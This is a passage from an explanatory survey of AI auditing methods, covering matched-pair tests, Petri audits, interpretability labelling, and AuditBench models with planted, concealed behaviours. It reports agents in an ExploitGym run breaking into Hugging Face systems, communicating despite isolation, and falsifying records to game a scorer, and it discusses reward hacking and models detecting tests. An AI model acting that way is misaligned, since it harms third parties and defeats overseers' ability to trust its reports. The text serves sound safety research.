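The chatbot fails on 46 of the 100 messages with the claim of expertise and on 4 of the 100 without it, a difference of 42 percentage points. Treating the two sets as independent samples gives the uncertainty:

standard error = √(0.46 × 0.54/100 + 0.04 × 0.96/100) = 0.0536

95% interval = 0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.0536, or about 31 to 53 points

The messages come in pairs, so the exact interval also depends on which ones failed. It is 32 to 52 if the four messages that failed without the claim also failed with it, and 31 to 53 if all four passed with it. In both cases, chance is a very poor explanation of the difference. Topic and tone cannot explain it either, since they are the same within each pair. For this chatbot and messages of this kind, adding the claim makes failure much more likely.

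She still doesn't know which property of the added sentence matters. "I'm an accountant" signals expertise, but it also makes the message longer and makes the customer sound confident. She can test whether expertise matters with a third version of each message, in which the customer is a gardener. If those messages also fail 45 per cent of the time, the customer's expertise isn't causing the failures.

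Some of the 42 points could also come from the judge model, which may be more inclined to score the reply as a confirmation after reading "I'm an accountant". She can remove the sentence before the judge sees the conversation.

The result also does not show how much the cue matters in practice. If 2 per cent of real customers claim expertise and the two failure rates hold for them, the chatbot fails 4.8 per cent of the time overall, and only about a fifth of those failures involve the cue. The failure that the customer complained about may well have occurred without it. Since failures occur without the cue and 54 of the messages with it passed, the cue is neither necessary nor sufficient for a failure.

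### The objection that red teaming only finds faults

The matched pairs help explain the faults that red teaming finds, because they identify a condition that changes the failure rate when the auditor adds or removes it. The bank can use that knowledge to predict failures and to check whether a repair works. An audit that stops at a sorted list of faults does not explain them.

Biecek and Samek recount the familiar example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background. Researchers discovered this with an interpretability tool, but a tester could also have shown it by photographing huskies on snow and on grass. Collecting misclassified huskies would not have been enough, because huskies in snow may also differ from other huskies in pose or lighting.

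The objection is still partly right, because the pairs don't show how a claim of expertise leads the network to agree, and that process could differ between two networks.

A contrast also needs a baseline. Biecek and Samek cite a study that gave GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, pairs of clinical cases differing only in the patient's gender or race. The model gave different diagnoses or treatment suggestions in 37 per cent of the pairs. How much of this is due to gender and race depends on how often the model changes its answer when given the identical case twice. If it does so 5 per cent of the time, gender and race matter a lot, but if it does so 35 per cent of the time, they may hardly matter.

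### Early searches, and whether people can name the fault

Early red teaming of language models was a way to collect failures. Ganguli and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had people try to provoke harmful replies and published 38,961 of their attempts. Among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to provoke, but the other types tested showed no such trend. Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated the search. One model wrote test questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier picked out tens of thousands of offensive replies. Both studies were much better at finding and counting failures than at establishing what caused them.

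Testing whether people can get from such inputs to the right hypothesis requires a known fault. Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in an image classifier. Each made the network give a particular wrong label whenever a picture contained a certain trigger, which could be a small patch, a visual style or an ordinary object. The researchers then used input-synthesis tools, which, without starting from a data set, generate pictures that drive the network towards a chosen label. People looked at the synthetic pictures and tried to pick out the planted trigger from eight options.

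Researchers tested seven existing tools and two new variants. With the best one, people picked the correct fault from a list 49 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. An auditor without a list would probably do worse, because naming a fault unaided is harder. The researchers also tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of a picture that affect the output. These often failed to reveal the fault, even when given pictures containing the trigger.

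A 2024 competition invited better methods for the same task, and AuditBench later applied the idea of planted faults to language models. The 49 per cent result is old and comes from an old kind of network, but it shows that a hypothesis drawn from real failures can still be wrong.

### How Petri audits a model

Auditing agents are language models that carry out much of this procedure. A widely used open-source example is Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), which Anthropic released in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher starts with a hypothesis or concern and writes a "seed instruction", a short description of a scenario in ordinary language. In one such scenario, an AI financial adviser finds a file saying that, from tomorrow, it will be updated to recommend high-risk investments to every client to bring in more fees. The auditor's task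 is to find out how the adviser responds.

Three models then take part:

- The auditor plays the user and invents the surroundings, including files and the results of any tools. It adapts to what happens, and it can rewind the conversation and try a different continuation.
- The target is the model under investigation.
- The judge reads the finished transcript. It first extracts passages as evidence, then writes a summary and scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user.

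The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores, revises the seeds and runs the audit again. Rewinding corresponds to the search near the failures in the bank's audit. Early auditors rewound too little, and tended either to stop after one refusal or to press the target until it complied. They also asked leading questions, which tested whether the target would follow hints instead of what it would do without them.

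Anthropic's first trial ran 111 seeds on 14 target models. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which produced 555 conversations and 2,775 scores for each target. Anthropic warns that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms because they depend on the choice of seeds. Comparisons between targets are more informative, though judges have biases. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did.

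This gives a researcher a large, sorted collection of failures. Anthropic went further in a case study on whistleblowing, where a model reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to. The researchers read transcripts of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and came up with four conditions that might affect whether a model does this. They then varied each condition in controlled tests on several models and counted only the clearest cases, those the judge scored 9 or 10.

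| Suspected condition | Result |
|---|---|
| The model acts autonomously instead of reporting to a user | Whistleblowing much more likely |
| The organisation's leaders are involved in the wrongdoing | More likely; otherwise models preferred to raise the matter internally |
| The text contains dramatic cues, such as a remark that a regulator must not find out | A measurable effect in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 only |
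| There is real wrongdoing | More likely, but some models also reported harmless acts |

The harmless acts included a company secretly dumping clean water into the ocean, which the documents explicitly described as safe. Anthropic takes this as support for the idea that models partly respond to the shape of a story. The researchers got the idea that dramatic cues matter from one model's transcripts, but the effect did not appear in most of the other models. Without the controlled tests, they could easily have reported it as a general fact about language models.

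### Keeping everything else the same

Matched pairs are straightforward when the input is a single message. In a Petri audit, however, the auditor makes up the files, the user's replies and often the software around the target as it goes along. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that these differ on every run, which makes tests that vary one factor "noisy and confounded". Two conversations from the same seed may differ in many ways besides the one under study. Averaging over many runs reduces the noise, but it doesn't remove the confounding if the condition under study systematically leads the auditor to write a different kind of scene.

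The other problem is that targets sometimes recognise a test. For example, the messages in one of Anthropic's original transcripts carried dates in 2024, which a newer model could recognise as old. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the audit will overstate how well it normally behaves.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, added a classifier that prompts the auditor to rewrite anything implausible before the target sees it. The researchers also revised the old seeds and added 70 new ones, for a total of 181. Together, the classifier and the revised seeds produced a median reduction of 47.3 per cent in how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested. Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most targets.

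However, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the more realistic scenarios often hid the opportunity to misbehave among routine material, and some target models seem to have missed it. The old and new seeds therefore differ both in how realistic the scene is and in how easy the opportunity is to notice, so the scores alone can't show that realism makes models more restrained.

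In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) later gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments to use instead of invented material. They measured a "realism win rate", which reflects how hard it is to tell an audit transcript from a real interaction. In audits for reward hacking, where a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task, the rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, but the frequency of hacking did not change significantly. This is some evidence that the earlier, less realistic audits had measured reward hacking reasonably well, though most of the transcripts still looked artificial.

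Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic hopes the move will make its results look neutral. The new version separates the auditor from the target so users can change either one alone. It also works with Bloom, a tool for studying a chosen behaviour in depth. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software that surrounds it in actual use. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the target then sees the same system prompt and tool definitions as in production, so the auditor has less to invent. This also helps with matched pairs, because more of the scene stays fixed from run to run.

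### Other ways to search and compare

Petri's auditor follows written instructions, whereas Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has trained investigator models to do the searching. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), Li and colleagues gave an investigator a target behaviour and trained it to write varied prompts that bring the behaviour out. On one test, 85 per cent of its attempts made the model being tested state something false. The prompts are readable, so a person can look for what they share. This makes the investigator a good source of hypotheses, though someone still has to test them.

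Testers can also keep the prompt fixed and change the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) aims to detect policies that a company has built into its model without announcing them, such as avoiding certain political topics. There is no agreed correct answer to compare with, so the method puts the same questions to models from several companies. In one version, a judge model scores every reply for evasiveness and framing. For each question, the median score of the other models is subtracted from the score of the model being audited. The median of these differences measures how far the audited model deviates from the others, and a statistical test checks whether the deviation is larger than chance would produce.

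For China-related topics, Arbabi and Kerschbaum used 100 questions and eight models. They included DeepSeek-R1 twice, once on its maker's website and once on Amazon's servers. The underlying model is the same, so a difference between the two would point to the deployment. The method shows that a model is unusual on a subject, but not that the company intended this. Arbabi and Kerschbaum claim only that the model deviates from the others.

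### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

Investigators sometimes have to explain a failure after it has happened. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The break-in at first looked like an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions, which is how The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described it. The article also reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wanted inquiries into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment had produced them.

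Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt joined them from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI working with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

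Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the answer alone would have earned full marks. This behaviour would have been very hard to explain from a log of the agents' actions alone, but their written reasoning recorded the mistaken belief behind it.

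To examine motive more closely, the investigators had AI agents tag the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. One agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
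| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts, 97 and 89, are so close that they barely separate the two rival explanations. The conclusion relies more on a second classification, in which the scorer was the primary motive for about 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues say that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that they had no time to inspect the tags carefully. Another point also supports their conclusion. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so they would have had little reason to try to steal a solution.

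The tagging relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in harmless-sounding terms, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception by the analysis agents but could not rule it out.

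The records were also imperfect, because agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were all small, obvious experiments, but they might have missed more skilful ones. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues took no payment. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

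Even an accurate record of reasoning may not show what caused an action. Anthropic's researchers tested this with Petri on 8,000 logic questions. The auditor altered a model's written reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer, then let the model finish. On easier questions, models more often ignored the altered reasoning and gave their original answer, so the written reasoning had not determined that answer. The agents' reasoning in ExploitGym is somewhat more credible as a cause because the tasks are hard, but logic questions are very different from a hacking campaign that lasted for days.

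Wijk and colleagues also say that having an impossible task drives agents to look widely for ways to cheat. One agent gave a similar reason for its decision: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible. But the transcripts came only from agents that had used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Without transcripts from the rest, one cannot tell how much more often agents with impossible tasks joined in than agents with solvable ones.

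A matched test would give the same model solvable and impossible versions of a task, with and without messages from other agents, in a properly sealed environment. The investigators could not run this test on the internal model that ran about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to researchers.

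## Examples that show what an internal feature responds to

A researcher with white-box access to the bank's chatbot can look inside it for whatever makes it agree with accountants. She will find thousands of unlabeled numbers that change with every message. To label one, she usually collects the texts that raise it most and works out what they have in common, much as the auditor did with the chatbot's failures.

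The activation of a single neuron, or of a feature that a sparse autoencoder has separated from the rest, measures roughly how far the network's internal representation points in a certain direction. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. Language models now do most of this inspection.

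### From activations to a scored label

1. A program runs the model on a large body of text and records the feature's activation at every token. *Group-SAE* (2024) used 10 million tokens.
2. The program ranks the passages by their highest activation.
3. A language model, the explainer, reads the passages at the top and writes a short label. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), it read the top ten.
4. A scorer, usually another language model, receives the label and some other passages, and predicts which of them activate the feature. *Decoding Dark Matter* used five that did and five that did not.
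5. The program compares the predictions with the recorded activations.

If the passages in step 4 are new, this is a held-out prediction test, which has three common forms. In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations. In detection, the scorer decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it is given a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the label. Detection and fuzzing are often measured by balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on activating passages and its accuracy on the others.

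A label can score well on this test and still be wrong. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the label "stop" got a high score. For example, a test might use 50 passages containing "don't stop" and 50 random passages, one of which mentions a bus stop. A scorer that goes by the label "stop" would get all 50 "don't stop" passages and 49 of the random ones right, for a balanced accuracy of 99 per cent. If the test used 50 passages about bus stops and stop signs instead of the random ones, the scorer would get all of those wrong, and its balanced accuracy would fall to 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

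### What people learn from the strongest examples

For image networks, researchers can also synthesise an example. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and uses gradients to adjust the image, as an adversarial attack does, until it activates a unit very strongly. Its advocates hoped this would isolate the cause of the activation, which is hard to do with photographs because those that show a dog's eye nearly always show its face too.

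In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether such pictures help people predict what a unit does. Participants saw nine pictures that activated a unit of the image network Inception V1 very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In the first experiment, ten people were right 92 per cent of the time with photographs as examples, 82 per cent with synthetic pictures, and about half the time with no examples. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 91 per cent of the time with photographs and 72 per cent with synthetic pictures. Experts did no better than lay people.

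*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) gives a possible reason for the difference. It found that a network processed synthetic pictures and photographs along very different paths in most of its layers.

The 92 per cent is an upper limit, as Borowski and colleagues intended, because they took the test photographs from the extreme ends of the unit's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the same kind of test on nine image networks. With photographs as examples, people got about 80 per cent right, and the newer networks were no easier to predict than the oldest. For two of the networks, the researchers also took test photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, but kept the same examples. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. A photograph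 at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of photographs do, so the participants had learned to recognise only a tiny part of what the unit responds to.

An earlier experiment, reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested whether people knew which part of a picture mattered to a unit. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covered in a different place, and chose the copy that would still activate the unit strongly. They were right 60 per cent of the time without examples and only 66 to 67 per cent with them, and photographs had no advantage over synthetic pictures here. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reused the task with 174 participants and newer visualisations, and found that success depended on both the visualisation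 method and the network.

### A neuron with three meanings

In language models, the strongest examples can be misleading even when their common pattern is obvious. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model whose last layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers. They looked up the sentences that most activated neuron 221, which is one of those numbers. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about events and began with a date, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and bags. Anyone who had checked only one of these sources would have been confident in a description that covered only part of what the neuron responds to.

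To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14 per cent of random sets. But they also found one in 82 per cent of the sets that scored highest along a random direction, which nobody had reason to think BERT used. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four data sets.

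An invented network whose representations have only two numbers shows how this can happen.

| Kind of sentence | Data set | Representation | First number | Sum of both numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About songs | Questions | (3, 1) | 3 | 4 |
| About maths | Questions | (1, 4) | 1 | 5 |
| With dates | Encyclopedia | (6, −5) | 6 | 1 |
| About rivers | Encyclopedia | (2, 3) | 2 | 5 |

If the neuron is the first number, the questions that activate it most are all about songs, and the encyclopedia sentences that activate it most all contain dates. If a researcher arbitrarily picks the sum instead, the top examples are about maths and rivers, which look just as meaningful. Similar sentences lie close together, so almost any direction is likely to have a cluster of them at its far end. Bolukbasi and colleagues found both conditions in BERT: its representations separated the four data sets cleanly,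 and the top sentences for a meaningful-looking neuron tended to be close together. They think the annotators' imagination also contributed to the apparent patterns, since some annotators found patterns far more readily than others.

Mixing the data sets doesn't solve the problem. In the invented network, the top sentences for the first number would then all contain dates, and the songs would no longer appear. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses a mixed collection of texts to avoid the illusion, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if all the strongest examples came from one kind of text.

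BERT did have some directions with a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided sentences into five bands by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. Within a single data set, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of the pairs of neurons and words, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed the pattern in all four data sets. That is far more than would be expected by chance in all four, but fewer than one in ten of the patterns in any one data set held in all the others.

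### Weaker examples, near misses and interventions

One remedy is to include examples that activate the feature less strongly. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) gave the explainer 40 passages, four from each of ten levels of activation, and checked the labels' accuracy separately at each level. A label that is accurate only at the top level describes the feature's extremes. Not all papers follow this practice. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tells its judge model to treat the most active words in each passage as the primary evidence.

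Near misses show whether a label is too broad. For these, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects passages where the feature is inactive but another feature pointing in a similar direction is active. For a "don't stop" feature, they might well include passages about bus stops. The study also takes the test passages from separate articles and has two language models test each other's labels.

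Other researchers red-team a feature's label by constructing difficult cases. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), a language model looks for counterexamples to the claim that a feature detects reasoning. It writes texts that contain no reasoning but should still activate the feature, and it rewords passages of reasoning to stop the activation while keeping the meaning. If a recipe containing "therefore" activates the feature and a proof without that word does not, "reasoning" is the wrong label. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that what counts as a refutation depends on the claim, since a feature for a particular word may stop activating when that word is replaced.

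Even a perfect label only describes when the feature is active. The same survey distinguishes three claims about a sentiment feature: that it predicts the sentiment of a text, that researchers can use it to steer the model's output, and that the model itself uses it to judge sentiment. Testing the last claim requires an intervention. Suppose the researcher finds a feature in the bank's chatbot that is active whenever a customer claims expertise. The chatbot originally answered 46 of the 100 messages with such a claim incorrectly. She can set the feature to zero and run the same messages again. If the failures drop to about 4, the feature helps to cause them. She should also switch off a few unrelated features to check whether any disruption of that size has the same effect. If the chatbot still fails 46 times, the label may be right, but the feature isn't needed for the failure.

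*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) notes that if a researcher tries thousands of features, some will by chance appear to matter, and that interventions don't address this problem.

### High scores without reading the label

The scoring can also go wrong when a test can be passed without reading the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 random GPT-2 features, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. The site had cut the activating passages to 17 tokens around the point of highest activation, so in 91.3 per cent of them the peak fell on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the label, reached a balanced accuracy of 97.9 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent for the language models that had read the labels.

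Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks. When he placed the marks in the non-activating passages at random instead, the rule's score dropped to 88.0 per cent, and its lead was no longer statistically clear. But a second rule, which only counted the marks regardless of their positions, scored 96.9 per cent.

The scorers didn't necessarily cheat, since they rarely followed the middle token in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. But if a rule that ignores the label can do better than they did, a high score on this test is poor evidence that the label is correct. Chen therefore recommends reporting the best such rule next to every score, and repeating the test with the labels shuffled between features.

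Chen did this for 49 features, using passages cut at random points. A commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the correct labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. For an open model with eight billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. The labels clearly contain information, although a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of the variation in activation unexplained. Chen also cites a finding that common scoring methods give high scores to sparse autoencoders trained on untrained models with random weights, much as random directions in BERT can look meaningful.

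*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses intruder detection, in which a scorer has to spot the one passage in a group that does not activate the feature. This tests whether the other passages have something in common without anyone having to label the feature.

### Training examples behind a concept

The passages in these tests show what activates a feature in the trained model. The model may have learned the concept from different passages, and two methods from 2026 use influence functions to look for the ones it learned from.

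Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from the complaint that influence scores often pick out training texts that merely share words with the output. They replace the loss on the new case with the activation of a concept, such as "evil", on that case. If **v** is the concept's direction and *a*(*x*′) is the internal representation of the new input, the effect of removing a training example *z* becomes:

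change in the concept's activation on *x*′ ≈ (1/*n*) ∇(**v** · *a*(*x*′))ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

A negative result means the example strengthened the concept. The calculation takes as long as computing an ordinary influence score, so Kowal and colleagues also derive two shortcuts that need no gradients.

| Method | What it measures | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | Estimated effect of the example on the concept's activation | 1,170 |
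| Projection Difference | How much more strongly the concept is active for the training answer than for the model's own answer | 142 |
| Vector Filter | How strongly the concept is active for the training example | 57 |

The researchers tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad material about a narrow subject, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They used four training sets, each half harmless and half bad, with the bad half made up of insecure code, bad medical advice, misaligned opinions or faulty maths. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained the model and had a judge model rate how evil its answers were from 0 to 100.

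Concept Influence reduced the evil score more than ordinary influence functions on all four sets, although Kowal and colleagues claim only comparable performance in their abstract. Training on just the top 10 to 20 per cent of examples could make a model more evil than training on the whole set. The shortcuts did well when the bad material resembled the test questions, but the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty maths. That makes sense, because a wrong sum doesn't look evil even if training on it makes a model more evil.

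The ranking of the methods changed on real training data, where the Vector Filter, which needs the least computation, did best. Fine-tuning a model on a public collection of conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 per cent of the data that the Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same score for following instructions, but an evil score of 0.8. All these evil scores are very low on a scale of 100.

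Kowal and colleagues also grouped the influential examples by sparse autoencoder feature. For an answer that recommended violent revenge and mentioned privacy and speech laws, ordinary influence functions produced groups with labels such as "legal terms" and "tax relief", while Concept Influence produced groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. This supports their complaint about shared words, but the group names are feature labels from Neuronpedia, which are themselves uncertain. The autoencoder also came from a different model, Gemma, so the groups show how Gemma sorts the texts rather than how the misaligned model does.

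### Training examples behind a component

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traces a single component of a network to its training data. The paper mainly studies induction heads, which help language models continue a repeated pattern. When "Mrs" appears again in a text that has mentioned "Mrs Okafor", an induction head makes "Okafor" a more likely next word. The influence formula again needs only a small change. It uses a measure of how well the head does this job instead of the loss on the new case, and its gradients and Hessian cover only the head's own parameters.

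The researchers scored every text used in training while the heads formed, in four small Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then reran that part of the training. Leaving out the highest-scoring texts, at most 10 per cent of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those texts made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random texts had almost no effect. Deletion worked better here than when Luo and colleagues removed influential fine-tuning examples, perhaps because a head's function is much easier to measure than a tendency to decline questions.

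The influential texts mostly changed how fast the heads formed. Models trained with and without them eventually reached similar scores, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95 per cent of the texts in the period.

Many of these texts were highly repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX documents, database rows and meaningless strings of the same few letters. To test whether the repetition was responsible, the researchers had a language model extract the patterns from 2,000 top texts and write programs that generated new texts with the same structure. Adding these raised the induction score by 10 to 16 per cent in all four models. This is stronger evidence than a list of influential texts, because the new texts share little with the originals except their structure.

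The induction heads and the models' ability to use earlier context also improved and declined together. Chen, Luo and Pan describe this as direct causal evidence that the heads support that ability, but they concede that hidden confounders remain possible. Repetitive text may also train other components to use context, and changing the training data affects those components and the heads at once.

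An induction head is a convenient target because researchers already know what it does and can measure that without relying on a label. They would first have to establish what a sparse autoencoder feature responds to. Chen, Luo and Pan have so far published only preliminary examples of tracing such features to training data.

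## Tests of behavioural against internal methods

An auditor may learn what a model does sooner by talking to it than by labelling its features. Researchers compared the two approaches on the AuditBench and Pando model organisms by giving the same investigator different tools. On both sets, most internal tools added little to what the investigator could learn from the outputs.

### How AuditBench hides a behaviour

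Some of the 14 behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues planted appear in almost every conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model makes up citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers used two methods to train each behaviour into Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4, in which evaluators report the behaviour. When told in its instructions that it is PRISM-4, the model behaves as the documents describe.

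At this stage, the document-trained models confessed to their planted behaviours on about 51 per cent of test prompts and the transcript-trained ones on about 9 per cent, according to a blog post by Sheshadri and colleagues. The researchers therefore used a program to extract confessions and trained the models not to make them, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model only on corrected replies. KTO also uses the original confessions, marked as replies to avoid, and hides the behaviour better. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them give 56 models.

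### Thirteen configurations

The investigator is a program built on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target model and add to its instructions. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one extra tool. Nine of these tools are listed here, counting the two kinds of steering separately:

| Extra tool | What the investigator gets | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | A reply that begins with words the investigator chose | Black-box |
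| User sampling | A message that the target writes in the role of the user | Black-box |
| Text completion | The target's continuation of a plain text, outside any chat | Black-box |
| Petri | Summaries and transcripts from an automated Petri audit | Black-box |
| Steering towards honesty, or towards confession | A second reply, written while a program pushes the internal activity in that direction | White-box |
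| Sparse autoencoder | Labels of the features most active on 50 standard prompts | White-box |
| Logit lens | The words that a middle layer already favours | White-box |
| Activation oracle | Descriptions of the internal activity by a language model trained to interpret it | White-box |

The other three are "scaffolded" versions of the first three, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all on the target and returns the results.

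The investigator makes its ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each configuration 16 times on every model, or 896 times in total.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools were all black-box. Success rates were 58.0 per cent with scaffolded text completion, 53.2 per cent with scaffolded user sampling and 51.6 per cent with scaffolded prefilling. Without scaffolding, the same tools had success rates between 34.5 and 35.0 per cent, no better than chat alone. Steering towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 per cent.

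Allowing ten guesses is generous, because an investigator that submitted the same ten every time, three of which happened to match planted behaviours, would succeed on 21 per cent of the models without examining any of them. Low scores may therefore mean very little. The term "black-box" is also used loosely here. The chat tools resemble what most companies offer through their programming interfaces, but the best three require control over how a program formats the text, which an outside auditor may not have.

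The ranking depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. On document-trained models, scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 82.6 per cent after KTO. This is probably because a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 will readily write more of them, so the tool recovers some of the training material. A commercial model may not have learned its unwanted behaviours from documents that describe them.

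The internal tools helped most on document-trained models hidden by supervised fine-tuning, where the five averaged a success rate of 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 for chat alone. They made almost no difference on transcript-trained models hidden the same way. On models hidden by KTO, they averaged 3.5 points below chat alone for documents and 3.8 points below for transcripts. Transcript-trained models hidden by KTO were the hardest targets, with an average success rate of 22.2 per cent, and no tool of either kind beat chat alone on them by more than 2.1 points.

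The March 2026 blog post gives slightly different figures, such as about 37 per cent for chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues later found an error in the KTO training data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments, which probably explains the difference.

### Two behaviours that chat missed

One of the planted behaviours, Contextual Optimism, is to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. An investigator who never mentions Anthropic sees nothing unusual, and none of the internal tools helped uncover the behaviour.

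Using scaffolded user sampling, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. Supervised fine-tuning had hidden the behaviour in both models. The transcript-trained model had learned from conversations with Anthropic researchers, and when made to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced messages such as "I'm working at Anthropic on AI safety." The investigator sent such messages back to the model, received lavish praise, and compared this with the model's replies to people from other companies.

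This resembles the matched pairs in the audit of the bank's chatbot. The investigator used the tool to choose which condition to vary, then varied it. The evidence is the difference between the replies, which anyone who can chat with the model can check.

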